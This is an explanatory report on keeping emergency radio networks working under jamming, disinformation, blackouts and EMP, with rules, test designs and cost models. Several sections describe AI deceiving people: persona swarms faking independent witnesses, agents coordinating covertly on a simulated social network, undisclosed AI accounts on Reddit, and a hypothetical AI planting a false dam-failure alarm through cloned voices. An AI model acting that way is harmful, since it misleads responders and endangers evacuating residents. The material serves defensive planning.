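| HF | Anywhere with a working path to the receiver, even another continent | Easily: a voice net handles about 25 short messages an hour | Poorly at long range |
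| VHF and UHF | In line of sight of the receiver or repeater | Easily, and a repeater spreads one talker over a whole county | Well, if the signal lasts more than a few minutes |
| LoRa mesh | Usually within a few kilometres, or on high ground | Very easily on a public channel, because other radios repeat each message | With difficulty, because each burst lasts about a second |
| Satellite broadband | Near the user's terminal | With difficulty: the recipient's inbox fills long before the link does | Fairly well, because the jammer is close and powerful |

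Operators should rule out ordinary faults before they suspect an attack. If radio noise continues after they disconnect the antenna, it comes from the radio or its power supply. If a station 50 kilometres away has the same trouble on HF, the ionosphere is a more likely cause than a local jammer.

Shorter links resist jamming better. On a clear VHF path, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a transmitter one kilometre away is received with 100 times the power of one from an equally powerful jammer ten kilometres away. A utility that expects jamming can add a relay between two sites to shorten each link, or use a directional antenna pointed at the station it needs to receive.

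### Starlink in Iran

Iran shut down its internet twice in 2026, from 8 to 25 January and from 1 March to 26 May, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026). Starlink was one of the few ways around the shutdowns. Iranian law bans it, but digital activists estimated that the country had about 50,000 terminals, Lawfare reports.

Iran's government was probably jamming Starlink's signals in January and spoofing the GPS signals that terminals need, according to Roulette and Bryan-Low's *Analysis-Musk’s Starlink faces high-profile security test in Iran crackdown* (2026). Estimates of the damage vary widely. Amir Rashidi of the human rights organization Miaan Group gave a widely quoted figure of 80% of data packets lost, but Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* points out that this figure rests on anonymous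 reports from users. The best published measurement covers a single terminal, which detected false GPS signals and lost 20% of its packets over 24 minutes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026).

The Space Review reports disruption of up to 80% in the region between 28 February and 30 April, but that is the worst case, and most users may have lost far less. The typical loss is hard to determine from outside because, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), the usual monitoring tools are poor at detecting jamming that affects only part of a country.

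Volodymyr Stepanets, who has helped Ukrainian troops use Starlink, thought the disruption in Iran was mostly limited to parts of Tehran and other big cities. He says the large jammers Russia uses against Starlink affect a zone only about ten kilometres across (Pultarova and Kim, 2026, *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People*). SpaceX has developed software that lets a terminal find its position from Starlink's own satellites when GPS is unreliable. Stepanets believed that Iranian users had this software, but he inferred this from reports of working terminals.

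Nariman Gharib, the Iranian activist who analysed the single terminal's data, said its user might still manage text messages but not video calls. If each attempt to send a packet independently has a 20% chance of failing, at least one of three attempts succeeds 99% of the time. Even at 80% loss, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time, which is good enough for a text but not for a video call. A planner who expects jamming should therefore keep essential messages to a few packets.

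Enough of Starlink's service survived to carry some video files. A researcher at Amnesty International told Roulette and Bryan-Low that the organization had verified dozens of videos of the January crackdown, and that almost all probably came from people with access to Starlink.

Iranian officials contradict one another about Starlink. AFP's *Accès internet* (2026) reports that the head of the national cybersecurity centre said in October that Iran had disabled terminals in January, but did not explain how. A week earlier, a deputy telecommunications minister had complained that the spread of Starlink would end government control of the internet. He warned that the authorities might have to cut the electricity in the next crisis.

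Direction finding helps a county during a flood but endangers people whose government is hunting for them. A Starlink terminal transmits, so searchers can detect it. Pultarova and Kim describe drones flying over homes to look for dishes, and a raid near Tehran in which 14 young protesters were arrested.

### Synthetic messages and false witnesses

In early October 2024, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, spread on social media as a photograph from Hurricane Helene. It stirred sympathy and political anger, but it contained no instructions to go anywhere. Written rumours, which didn't require AI, did more practical harm. FEMA had to publish a web page rebutting false claims, including one that it was seizing donated supplies. After a report of an armed threat, the agency moved some staff from door-to-door visits to fixed sites. The Association of State Dam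 Safety Officials listed erroneous news reports and social media, along with the loss of phones and email, among the problems for a panel on Helene to discuss.

AI makes it easy to fake large numbers of witnesses. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how one attacker could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own name, memories and writing style, whose agreement would look like independent confirmation. The paper also cites evidence that a large volume of messages doesn't guarantee influence. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

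Such personas may need little supervision. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network in which ten AI agents promoted a political candidate among 40 others that played ordinary users. The ten were told only their goal in one version, were also told who their teammates were in a second, and met regularly to vote on tactics in a third. They coordinated almost as well in the second version as in the third. The ordinary users were all AI agents too, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people such a team would fool.

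Researchers from the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts that argued with people on a Reddit debating forum from November 2024 to March 2025, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). Reddit later banned the accounts and called the experiment deeply wrong.

Filters that look for copied text will catch fewer coordinated campaigns of false messages than they used to. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of crisis discussion on Telegram, notes that a language model can reword or translate every message, which removes the overlap used to detect coordinated accounts. Because the wording is now very weak evidence, an overloaded emergency centre has to sort messages by who sent them and how the senders know what they are reporting.

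Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully automatic disinformation campaigns at scale, and expect campaigns run by people working with AI to come first. Their paper, which concentrates on Mali and Ethiopia, also describes how a false story could spread offline. Journalists, teachers or religious leaders might read it online and repeat it on the radio or in conversation, without the clues that could have exposed it. A correction posted online may never reach the people who heard the story second-hand. A radio net faces the same danger whenever an operator reads out something from a phone.

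### Rules for a net under attack

The utility and its county could run their net by the following rules.

1. Net control keeps a printed roll of member stations, with each one's location and method of authentication. It calls members in turn and sends everyone else to a separate open channel.
2. Each station has a quota, for example two 500-character reports every four hours. If all 50 sites used it, they would take 134 of the 240 minutes, and a thief with one site's key could claim less than three. A quota can't silence a transmitter that ignores it, but it stops relays and staff from wasting time on the excess.
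3. Among messages of equal urgency, authenticated ones go first. A stranger's report of a heart attack still goes ahead of a member's fuel request. If each challenge takes 15 seconds, a voice net's capacity falls from about 25 short messages an hour to 23.
4. A printed card lists backup frequencies for day and night. Stations move after two failed calls, without announcing it, and check the original channel every hour for anyone left behind. An AI system with a suitable receiver may find the new channel quickly, so moving buys time and little else.
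5. Headquarters moves people or supplies only when two members have each seen the problem themselves or read it from separate instruments.
6. Every message states how the sender knows: "seen", "heard by radio", or "phone or internet". Gateways add the last label automatically, and relays copy it unchanged.
7. Net control logs every correction under the number of the message it corrects, sends it to each station that received the original and asks for confirmation. Cancelling a warning takes as much proof as issuing one, since a false all-clear can also kill people.

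The fifth rule depends on the reports being independent, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that in a severe storm a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. A member near the dam reports a real failure 90% of the time, and gives a false report in 1% of the hours when the dam is intact. After one report, the chance that the dam has failed is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. A second, independent report raises it to 89%. If the second member is repeating the first, or 20 online accounts all belong to one attacker, the chance stays at 8%.

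### The false report about Walters Dam

At 3:30 p.m. on 27 September 2024, as Helene flooded the Pigeon River, the National Weather Service warned people in eastern Tennessee that Walters Dam had failed. Its *Flash Flood Warning* (2024) listed the source as "Dam operator". According to WBIR's *Cocke Co. leaders investigating false report that Walters Dam had failed*, Cocke County Mayor Rob Mathis and the state emergency agency, TEMA, also issued urgent warnings. WCNC reported that everyone in downtown Newport had to leave immediately.

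The dam had not failed. Its owner, Duke Energy, told WPLN it had not reported a problem there. The Weather Service cancelled the warning after 64 minutes, and county officials later said they were still investigating where the report had come from. None of these accounts suggests that anyone planted the report or that AI was involved.

The warning included estimates of when the flood would arrive at each place, which show what it would have cost to wait for confirmation.

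| Minutes after a complete failure | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | Water reaches the state line |
| 30 | Water reaches Hartford, the nearest town |
| 64 | The Weather Service cancels the warning |
| 120 | Water reaches the Highway 25 bridge east of Newport |
| 150 | Water reaches downtown Newport |

If the report had been correct and officials had waited to verify it, the water would have reached Hartford 34 minutes before they had an answer and Newport 86 minutes after. The two-witness rule therefore needs a deadline for each place, which is the water's arrival time minus the time people need to get out. If clearing downtown Newport takes an hour, headquarters can spend up to 90 minutes looking for a second witness, but Hartford has to start evacuating on the first authenticated report.

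An 8% chance of failure can easily justify evacuating. If a failure would kill 100 people who stayed, and an evacuation over flooded roads would kill one on average, leaving is safer whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%.

Cocke County's evacuation was worthwhile even though the report was false. The river at Newport rose at least five feet above its previous record, according to WPLN. WVLT's *TEMA* (2024) reported that the mayor and TEMA kept the evacuation order in force after the correction. Mathis later credited the report and the quick response with saving lives (Moody, in *When the Waters Rose*). He has an interest in defending his decision, but the record flood supports his claim.

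A second alarm that night became more definite as people passed it on. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns Nolichucky Dam, warned that failure was imminent because the water was rising two feet an hour and staff could not see the dam. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2024), issued at 11:35 p.m., said the dam's operators had reported that it had failed, but the dam held.

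A report is easier to check if it includes a measurement, because a second observer could confirm or correct the number. The same morning, an alert for Lake Lure Dam in North Carolina gave the official danger level and the reason for it, water flowing over low arches at an elevation of 992.1 feet, according to the Town of Lake Lure's *Hurricane Helene Summary Memo*.

Corrections also have to name the dam. TEMA's *Flash Report #4 Hurricane Helene* listed the news that Walters Dam had not failed beside the active alert for Nolichucky Dam. Someone living below Nolichucky who heard only that "the dam has not failed" might have gone home.

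An AI system could plant the Walters report on purpose. It could post alarms online from 40 invented residents and phone a fire captain in the cloned voice of a dam operator. A captain who believed the call would report the failure over the net with a valid code.

| Rule | Invented residents | The captain's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roll of members | Keeps them off the net | Misses it, because the captain is a member |
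| Quota | Adds nothing if the roll has worked | Misses it, because one message is enough |
| Priority for authenticated traffic | Puts them behind equally urgent member reports | Makes matters worse by speeding it up |
| Frequency change | No effect | Helps only if someone is also jamming the real dam staff |
| Two witnesses | Rejects them, because no member has seen the dam | Catches it if another member looks at the dam, but not if that member got the same call |
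| Source label | Marks them as coming from the internet | Catches it if the captain writes "phone", but not if he writes "dam operator" |
| Log of corrections | Helps members answer the rumour | Limits the harm once somebody has checked |

The captain's report passes four of the seven rules. The two that can stop it both concern how he knows, and that check can easily go wrong. The Weather Service's warning named a source, but the dam's owner denied having made the report. The label should include the name of the person who saw the damage and a way to reach that person over a different link. The county could also recruit a member at the state line, who would probably know after about 20 minutes whether a wave had come down the river. That would be too late to spare Hartford the evacuation but early enough to spare Newport.

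### Strangers who need help

Strict rules would have excluded some of the people who helped most during Hurricane Helene. Dan Gitro, who ran the Mount Mitchell net from outside the disaster area, would probably not have been on a roll, and neither would Ruth Hall's neighbour in the earlier example. Both could have ended up on the open channel, which an attacker can flood.

Staff who handle 25 calls for help an hour can clear five genuine ones in 12 minutes. If an attacker adds 100 false calls in random order, clearing the queue takes more than four hours, and a genuine caller waits about two hours on average. Closing the open channel would protect the staff's time but block all five genuine calls.

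A better approach is to require more proof when acting on a false message would do more harm. If a stranger says a woman has run out of insulin, net control can ask the nearest member to knock on her door, which wastes only a few minutes if the call is false. But a member should confirm the emergency before net control sends the county's only helicopter. An attacker could still exhaust members with false errands, so net control should watch for areas where members find nobody in trouble on several visits in a row, and ask callers there for a second detail. It should keep answering those callers, because a real victim may live on the same road.

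The county can also open fire stations and schools where residents report in person to a member with a radio. This limits false reports, because an AI system can't appear in person and a human accomplice can only be at one site at a time. People trapped at home or cut off by a washed-out bridge can't reach these sites, so the open channel still needs an operator who listens to people nobody can vouch for.

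## Powering, testing and paying for the fallback

An operator who listens day and night for calls from strangers needs a radio that stays on through a long blackout. Batteries power it at first, but generator fuel may be scarce for weeks, so a planner has to know how much energy the station uses and what will supply it once the batteries run down.

### Sizing a battery and solar panels

A typical 100-watt HF radio draws about 1 amp from a 12-volt battery while receiving and 20 amps while transmitting. If it transmits a tenth of the time, it draws an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 amps, or about 70 amp-hours a day. A full 100 amp-hour battery would last 34 hours. Lead-acid batteries wear out quickly if drained past half, so an owner who stops there would get only 17 hours. Lithium iron phosphate batteries can safely discharge most of their capacity.

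Seventy amp-hours at 12.8 volts is about 900 watt-hours. Solar installers measure sunshine in sun-hours, the number of hours of full-strength sun that would deliver the same energy as the whole day's sunlight. At four sun-hours, the station needs 900 / 4 = 225 watts of panel. Heat, dirt, wiring and charging waste about a quarter of the output, so the station actually needs roughly 300 watts.

A 300-watt panel replaces each day's use but leaves nothing to refill the battery after bad weather. *A Low Cost Real-Time Transient Recorder for High Voltage Systems* describes a more cautious design for monitoring equipment that uses 30 watts, close to the radio's average of 37. The battery is sized for four cloudy days in a row, and the panel is sized to recharge it in one winter day. By the same rule, the radio needs 280 amp-hours of battery and about 900 watts of panel before losses. With 600 watts,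 the battery would take about four days to refill while the radio kept running, which many stations could accept.

The answer varies greatly between stations. The table applies the same currents to the water utility from the traffic budget, at a data rate of 50 bits per second.

| Station | Time transmitting per day | Use per day | How long 100 amp-hours last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio on the air a tenth of the time | 2.4 hours | 70 amp-hours | 34 hours |
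| Pumping station that sends six reports and listens all day | 8 minutes | 27 amp-hours | Nearly 4 days |
| Pumping station that switches on for 15 minutes every four hours | 8 minutes | 4 amp-hours | More than 3 weeks |
| Headquarters that sends a full-length reply to every report | 6 hours 40 minutes | 151 amp-hours | 16 hours |

Headquarters needs more than five times as much energy as a pumping station that keeps its receiver on all day, so identical battery kits for every site would be a mistake. A pumping station can save most of its energy by turning the receiver on only at fixed times, but headquarters can't reach it between those times.

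The radio's computer may use more power than the radio. A laptop that draws 20 watts all day adds about 38 amp-hours to the battery's daily load, so staff should shut it down between reports. They can also halve the transmitter's power, which weakens the signal by only 3 decibels. The only reliable way to check these estimates is to put a meter on the battery and run the station for several days with the mains switched off.

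### How a nuclear pulse damages equipment

Batteries and solar panels matter most in outages that last for months, which a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could cause. In a HEMP, gamma rays from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere knock electrons off air molecules. The earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, making them radiate an intense pulse that reaches the ground within a fraction of a second.

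Every wire acts as an antenna for the pulse and carries a sudden high voltage into anything attached to it. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* compares the effect to a more powerful lightning strike. The pulse rises much faster than lightning, so an ordinary surge protector may react too late. A slower disturbance follows, lasting up to several minutes, and drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat large transformers, and manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to build replacements.

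A small radio has short internal wires, so it may well survive an electromagnetic pulse that brings down the grid. The main danger to it comes from any long cables attached to it.

| Precaution | What it protects | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnecting the antenna, power and data cables | Electronics, from surges that long wires collect | Nobody did it beforehand, or the field damages short wires inside |
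| Keeping the set in a closed metal box | Electronics, from the field itself | The lid has gaps, or a cable passes through the wall |
| Fitting fast surge arresters to every cable | A station in use, to some extent | The arrester is too slow, or the surge is too large |
| Storing a spare in another town | The service, if the first set fails | The same pulse damages both |

Staff may have a day or more of warning before a solar storm but none before a nuclear explosion. They can't count on disconnecting the working station in time, so it makes more sense to protect a spare. The metal box should hold a radio, microphone, fuses, cables, an offline laptop and the solar charge controller, which is easy to forget. Lithium batteries usually contain a control circuit that could fail, so the utility might keep a lead-acid battery as well. Staff can check that both radios still work by swapping the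 spare with the one in use every few months.

Every 20 decibels of shielding cuts the strength of the field to a tenth. Designers often assume a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. A building with metal siding that provides 20 decibels would leave 5,000 volts per metre inside, while a military shelter with 80 decibels would leave 5. A metal bin could fall almost anywhere in that range, depending on its lid. As a rough check, staff can tune a battery-powered FM radio to a strong station and shut it inside the bin. If the radio keeps playing, the bin leaks, but a bin that silences the radio may still leak at other frequencies.

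Nobody can say with confidence how many radios would fail in a HEMP. The Starfish Prime test in 1962 put out some street lights in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away, but most electrical equipment there kept working. Modern electronics may be more easily damaged. *Vulnerability of populations and the urban health care systems* expects the pulse from an explosion near the ground to destroy most plugged-in hospital equipment nearby, and says unplugged equipment "may or may not be affected". That pulse reaches only 3 to 8 kilometres, so the paper's predictions are a poor guide to HEMP.

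Estimates of the affected area also differ. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* estimates that one explosion could affect the whole contiguous United States, about 8 million square kilometres. Vermeer, writing for RAND, estimates that it would take 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to strong fields, or about 100,000 square kilometres each. Both could be right if weaker fields still do some damage. Given this uncertainty, a water utility can justify buying a metal box and a spare radio, which cost little, but probably not a shielded room.

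### A test with pass marks

A utility should test whether a tired employee can get a fuel request to the right desk at 3 a.m. If two experienced operators exchange greetings on a Saturday morning, that shows only that their radios work. The utility should set the pass criteria before the test, because people tend to excuse poor results once they have seen them.

The targets below suit a 24-hour test in which each of the 50 sites sends six reports. Planners with different deadlines would choose others.

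| Measure | How to check it | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages delivered | Count the reports that reach the right person | At least 285 of 300 |
| Delay | Compare the time of writing with the time the recipient reads it | 95% of routine reports within four hours, and every urgent one within 30 minutes |
| Errors | Compare each delivered report with a sealed copy | No wrong figure in an urgent message, and mistakes in at most 1% of other entries |
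| False messages accepted | Plant false orders and reports | Nobody acts on any of them |
| Genuine messages refused | Count the real messages that staff reject as false | No more than 3 of 300 |
| Independence | Disconnect the internet, mobile phones and mains power | The test continues for the full 24 hours |

The organizers of a test write the messages beforehand and give them to the sites at set times. ARRL (2016) followed this method in its guidelines for testing the National Traffic System, the amateur radio network that relays written messages across the United States. Exercise designers and FEMA drafted the messages and gave them to selected volunteers. ARRL's *Evaluation Report National Traffic System Performance Cascadia Rising Exercise* (2016) measures accuracy and delivery time separately, which is sensible because a fast message with the wrong drug dose is worse than an accurate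 one that arrives late.

Evaluators should track messages all the way to the final recipient, because each person who relays them could pass an individual test while the chain as a whole fails. If four people handle each message in turn and each gets 95% of messages through correctly, only about 81% (0.95⁴) arrive intact.

The false messages should imitate different attacks. Some should have no authentication code, and others should reuse an old one or arrive in a cloned voice. A few should come from a genuine member with a valid code who believes a planted rumour and passes it on. Every message in the test should begin with the word "exercise", and an umpire at each site should stop anyone about to open a valve.

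Testing staff with only a few false messages shows little about how reliably they catch them. If staff accept 5% of false messages, they still have a 60% chance of catching all ten in a test. With 60 false messages, the chance of catching them all falls to about 5%. The utility could plant 15 in each of four tests a year and judge the combined results.

A test has to disconnect staff for real, because if they only pretend that the internet is down, every laptop clock, cloud login and online address book keeps working. The organizers should unplug the routers and collect the phones, apart from one that an umpire keeps for real emergencies. They also need to ask the owners of any repeaters and Winlink gateways to take them offline. A message that travels over any link the organizers have ruled out counts as lost.

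### What Cascadia Rising found

FEMA's largest exercise of 2016, Cascadia Rising, ran from 7 to 10 June in the Pacific Northwest. The scenario, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami, began with a blackout of all conventional communications, according to ARRL's *Pacific Northwest Earthquake Exercise Reaching for Realistic Response Scenario* (2016). Amateur radio teams in Oregon and Washington opened an emergency voice net on HF and sent email by Winlink.

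During the Cascadia Rising exercise, Clallam County, on Washington's north-western coast, found that it needed more amateur radio operators. Staff also struggled to follow what was happening without mobile phones or computers, according to Peninsula Daily News' *Cascadia Rising exercise data being crunched in Clallam County; communication already highlighted*. The town of Forks did better by sending runners with written messages. These were the organizers' first impressions, before they had compiled their data, but such problems appear only when people have to work without their phones.

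Many agencies in Oregon could not contact outside partners because they lacked contact details and didn't know enough about their backup equipment, according to the Oregon Office of Emergency Management's *Cascadia Rising 2016 Exercise Oregon Statewide After-Action Report* (2017). A printed list would have supplied the missing contact details at almost no cost.

Two smaller exercises that year tested links between amateurs and government. In a Washington National Guard exercise from 30 March to 3 April, military and civilian stations passed voice and data on shared frequencies near 5 MHz. In its review, the Guard called this by far the exercise's biggest success, according to ARRL's *Amateur Radio Praised Following Participation in Washington Interoperability Exercise* (2016).

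On 21 December, FEMA's region for Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington held a net on the same band. ARRL's *FEMA Interoperability Exercise Deemed a Success* (2016) reports 48 check-ins, 42 of them from amateurs, and a first attempt to broadcast data to distant stations. The organizer was pleased, but her figures include only six government stations from four states. A check-in shows that a station can reach net control, which is much easier than delivering a correct message.

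Exercises also overstate how available volunteers would be in an emergency, because volunteers know the date in advance. Oregon's amateur radio operators have done well in drills of four to six hours across about 20 counties, but after an earthquake many of them would be looking after their families or cut off by impassable bridges. At least one of the utility's tests each year should start without notice.

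### What the utility would pay

Training and tests cost more than the equipment. Suppose each of the utility's 51 stations needs $5,000 of equipment, including batteries, panels and a boxed spare. If the equipment lasts ten years, it costs about $25,000 a year. If two people at each station spend four days a year on training and tests, at $300 a day, their time costs about $122,000 a year. Cutting the training would save most of the money, but staff would not be able to use the radios.

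The total cost is roughly $150,000 a year, or $3 million over 20 years. If the utility expects one long outage in that time, the fallback would have to prevent $3 million of damage in that outage to break even. American regulators typically value a life saved at more than $10 million, so a one-in-three chance of saving one life would be enough. These prices are assumptions, which a planner can quickly replace with real ones.

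### A shortwave network for the whole world

The same question is much harder to answer for a catastrophe that stops electricity and industry worldwide. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers such a collapse after a solar storm, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a coordinated cyberattack or an extreme pandemic. Survivors would need instructions for finding safe water, keeping warm and growing food without fuel or factory-made fertilizer. Denkenberger and co-author Ross Tieman work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that develops plans for such catastrophes.

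To send out the instructions, the paper proposes a network called REtaining Civilization Using Radio (RECUR). Ten large shortwave stations, each able to transmit across oceans, would broadcast to 4,000 receivers, each with its own backup power and connected to a laptop and a printer. The estimated cost is $5 million. About 80% of the world's people would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, close enough to reach in a day without a vehicle.

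Four thousand receivers, each serving a radius of 40 kilometres, could plausibly reach 80% of the world's people. They would cover at most 20 million square kilometres, about 13% of the world's land, but most people live in a small part of that land. The greater worry is that each receiver would serve about 1.5 million people, since 80% of the world's population is more than six billion. Printing one sheet for every 100 people would take a 20-page-a-minute printer more than 12 hours. Local people would have to copy the instructions by hand or read them aloud, and planners would need to arrange that beforehand.

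At first the network would be one-way. The organizers would then connect surviving two-way radios so that cities could report what had gone wrong. The paper estimates that about 1.5 million amateurs worldwide can use shortwave, but leaves their stations out of its costing to be cautious. Receivers would also need to check digital signatures, since anyone with a powerful transmitter could broadcast false instructions to the same printers.

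Rivers, writing as a member of the ALLFED team, describes a version with more two-way links. It has around a dozen central stations, several hundred regional networks run by trained operators, and a few thousand receivers. It could also help power companies restart a collapsed grid. Rivers estimates that construction and shipping would cost $2 million to $10 million but expects the total cost to reach tens or even hundreds of millions.

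Rivers does not itemize the difference, but staffing and upkeep could easily account for it. If 300 regional stations each spent $10,000 a year on training, tests and repairs, they would cost $60 million over 20 years. The $5 million figure for RECUR is therefore better read as the price of the equipment than as the price of a working service.

### Comparing preparation with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether preparing for the loss of industry would do more good per dollar than research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can. They measured good as an increase in humanity's long-term potential, the value of everything people might achieve over thousands or millions of years.

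They built two models. Denkenberger supplied much of Model 1, and the rest came from an audience poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Sandberg chose the inputs for Model 2. The main averages for a worldwide loss of industry were as follows:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the catastrophe in a given year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
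| Long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Cost | About $30 million | About $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows suggests that preparation would preserve roughly 0.5% of humanity's long-term potential in Model 1 and 0.004% in Model 2, a gap of more than 100 times. Most of the gap comes from the third row, a guess about whether instructions and plans would work after a disaster that has never happened.

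The full calculation uses a range for each input and draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges. It includes smaller catastrophes that would disable a tenth of industry. For AI safety, it adapts an earlier model and assumes that $3 billion had already been spent on the field. The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar does less good as total spending grows, so the 30-millionth dollar of preparation does only 1/300 as much good as the 100,000th.

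The results give the share of combinations in which preparation did more good per dollar than AI safety.

| Money for preparation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next dollar, when almost nobody had spent anything | More than 99% | 99% |
| The average dollar of the whole programme | 95% | 76% |
| The last dollar of the programme | 88% | 50% |

In the paper's abstract, the 88% and 50% figures both refer to the 30-millionth dollar, but in its results section the 50% refers to the 50-millionth, the last dollar in Model 2.

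These percentages can mislead a donor who cares about the average benefit. In Model 2, the average dollar spent on preparation does more good than the average dollar spent on AI safety in 76% of combinations, but its mean benefit is only a fifth as large because AI safety occasionally does enormously more good. On the last dollar, preparation's mean benefit is a twentieth of AI safety's.

Radio accounts for $5 million of the programme, about a sixth of the cost in Model 1 and a tenth in Model 2. The programme also pays for writing and testing instructions and for government plans, and neither model estimates how much of the benefit comes from radio, so the 88% figure does not apply to a radio network by itself. But the other work would be worth much less if nobody could send out the instructions. ALLFED's existing research has little value in Model 2 because people might have no way to hear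 about it after the catastrophe.

### Objections to the models

Model 1's most influential guesses came from an audience at an effective altruism conference that had just heard a presentation on the subject. Respondents chose from four broad ranges for the damage to humanity's future. Half chose the highest, 10% to 100%, and the model counted each of those answers as 30%. Such a conference also attracts people who already worry about these catastrophes, so the poll is weak evidence of what engineers or historians would expect.

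In an online draft of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues said they were 99% to 100% confident that the next dollar should go to preparation. One commenter called that confidence crazy and asked them to present it as a model's output instead of their own belief. They agreed, and they warn in the published paper that errors in the models would probably lower the figures. Another commenter could not tell how a percentage of "far future potential" related to the risk of extinction.

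A third reader doubted that a catastrophe would make later ones more likely, because survivors might take prevention more seriously. Tieman replied that small groups struggling for food and water could not coordinate on global risks. Losing industry might improve the long-term future by slowing AI development more than safety research, but it would leave people exposed to other disasters and could end safety research.

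In a stress test of the inputs, AI safety became the better use of the next dollar on average only when seven inputs in Model 1, or four in Model 2, were set to pessimistic values at once. This offers limited reassurance, because someone who doubts one of these guesses will probably doubt several. When a reviewer put more sceptical numbers into a similar ALLFED model, on feeding people if something blocked the sun, confidence that the next dollar was better spent there than on AI safety fell from 95% to about 50%. Even 50% confidence is enough to justify some spending on a neglected problem, though not to claim near certainty.

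### How AI progress changes the comparison

The 2021 paper described the AI of its time as narrow, able to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but not to do people's work in general. Since then, AI systems have broken into simulated networks without human help, though nobody was defending them. This changes several of the inputs in different directions.

If total spending on AI safety reaches $30 billion, ten times what the paper assumed, the next dollar would do a tenth as much good under the paper's rule of diminishing returns. That favours preparation. AI would also strengthen the case for preparation if it doubled the yearly chance of losing industry, for example through cyberattacks on power grids. But if AGI will transform the world within five years, for better or worse, preparation that Model 2 expected to be useful for 20 years has only a quarter of that time to be useful.

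Together, these changes would multiply preparation's relative value by 10 × 2 / 4 = 5. In Model 2, the benefit of the last dollar spent on preparation would rise from a twentieth of AI safety's mean benefit to a quarter. If faster progress also made safety research five times as valuable, the ratio would return to a twentieth. None of these multipliers is measured, and different expectations about AI could reverse the result.

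The two causes have also become harder to separate. The paper mentions that people might shut down electricity worldwide to stop a rogue AI. Responders would then need radio as much as survivors of a solar storm would, so a donor could reasonably count part of the network's cost as AI safety spending.

Donors would learn more from a small trial than from another poll. At the paper's prices, one transoceanic station and 20 receivers would cost no more than $500,000. The organizers could disconnect the internet at all 20 sites, broadcast a page of instructions along with a few forgeries, and count how many sites printed the genuine page and delivered it to the nearest village.
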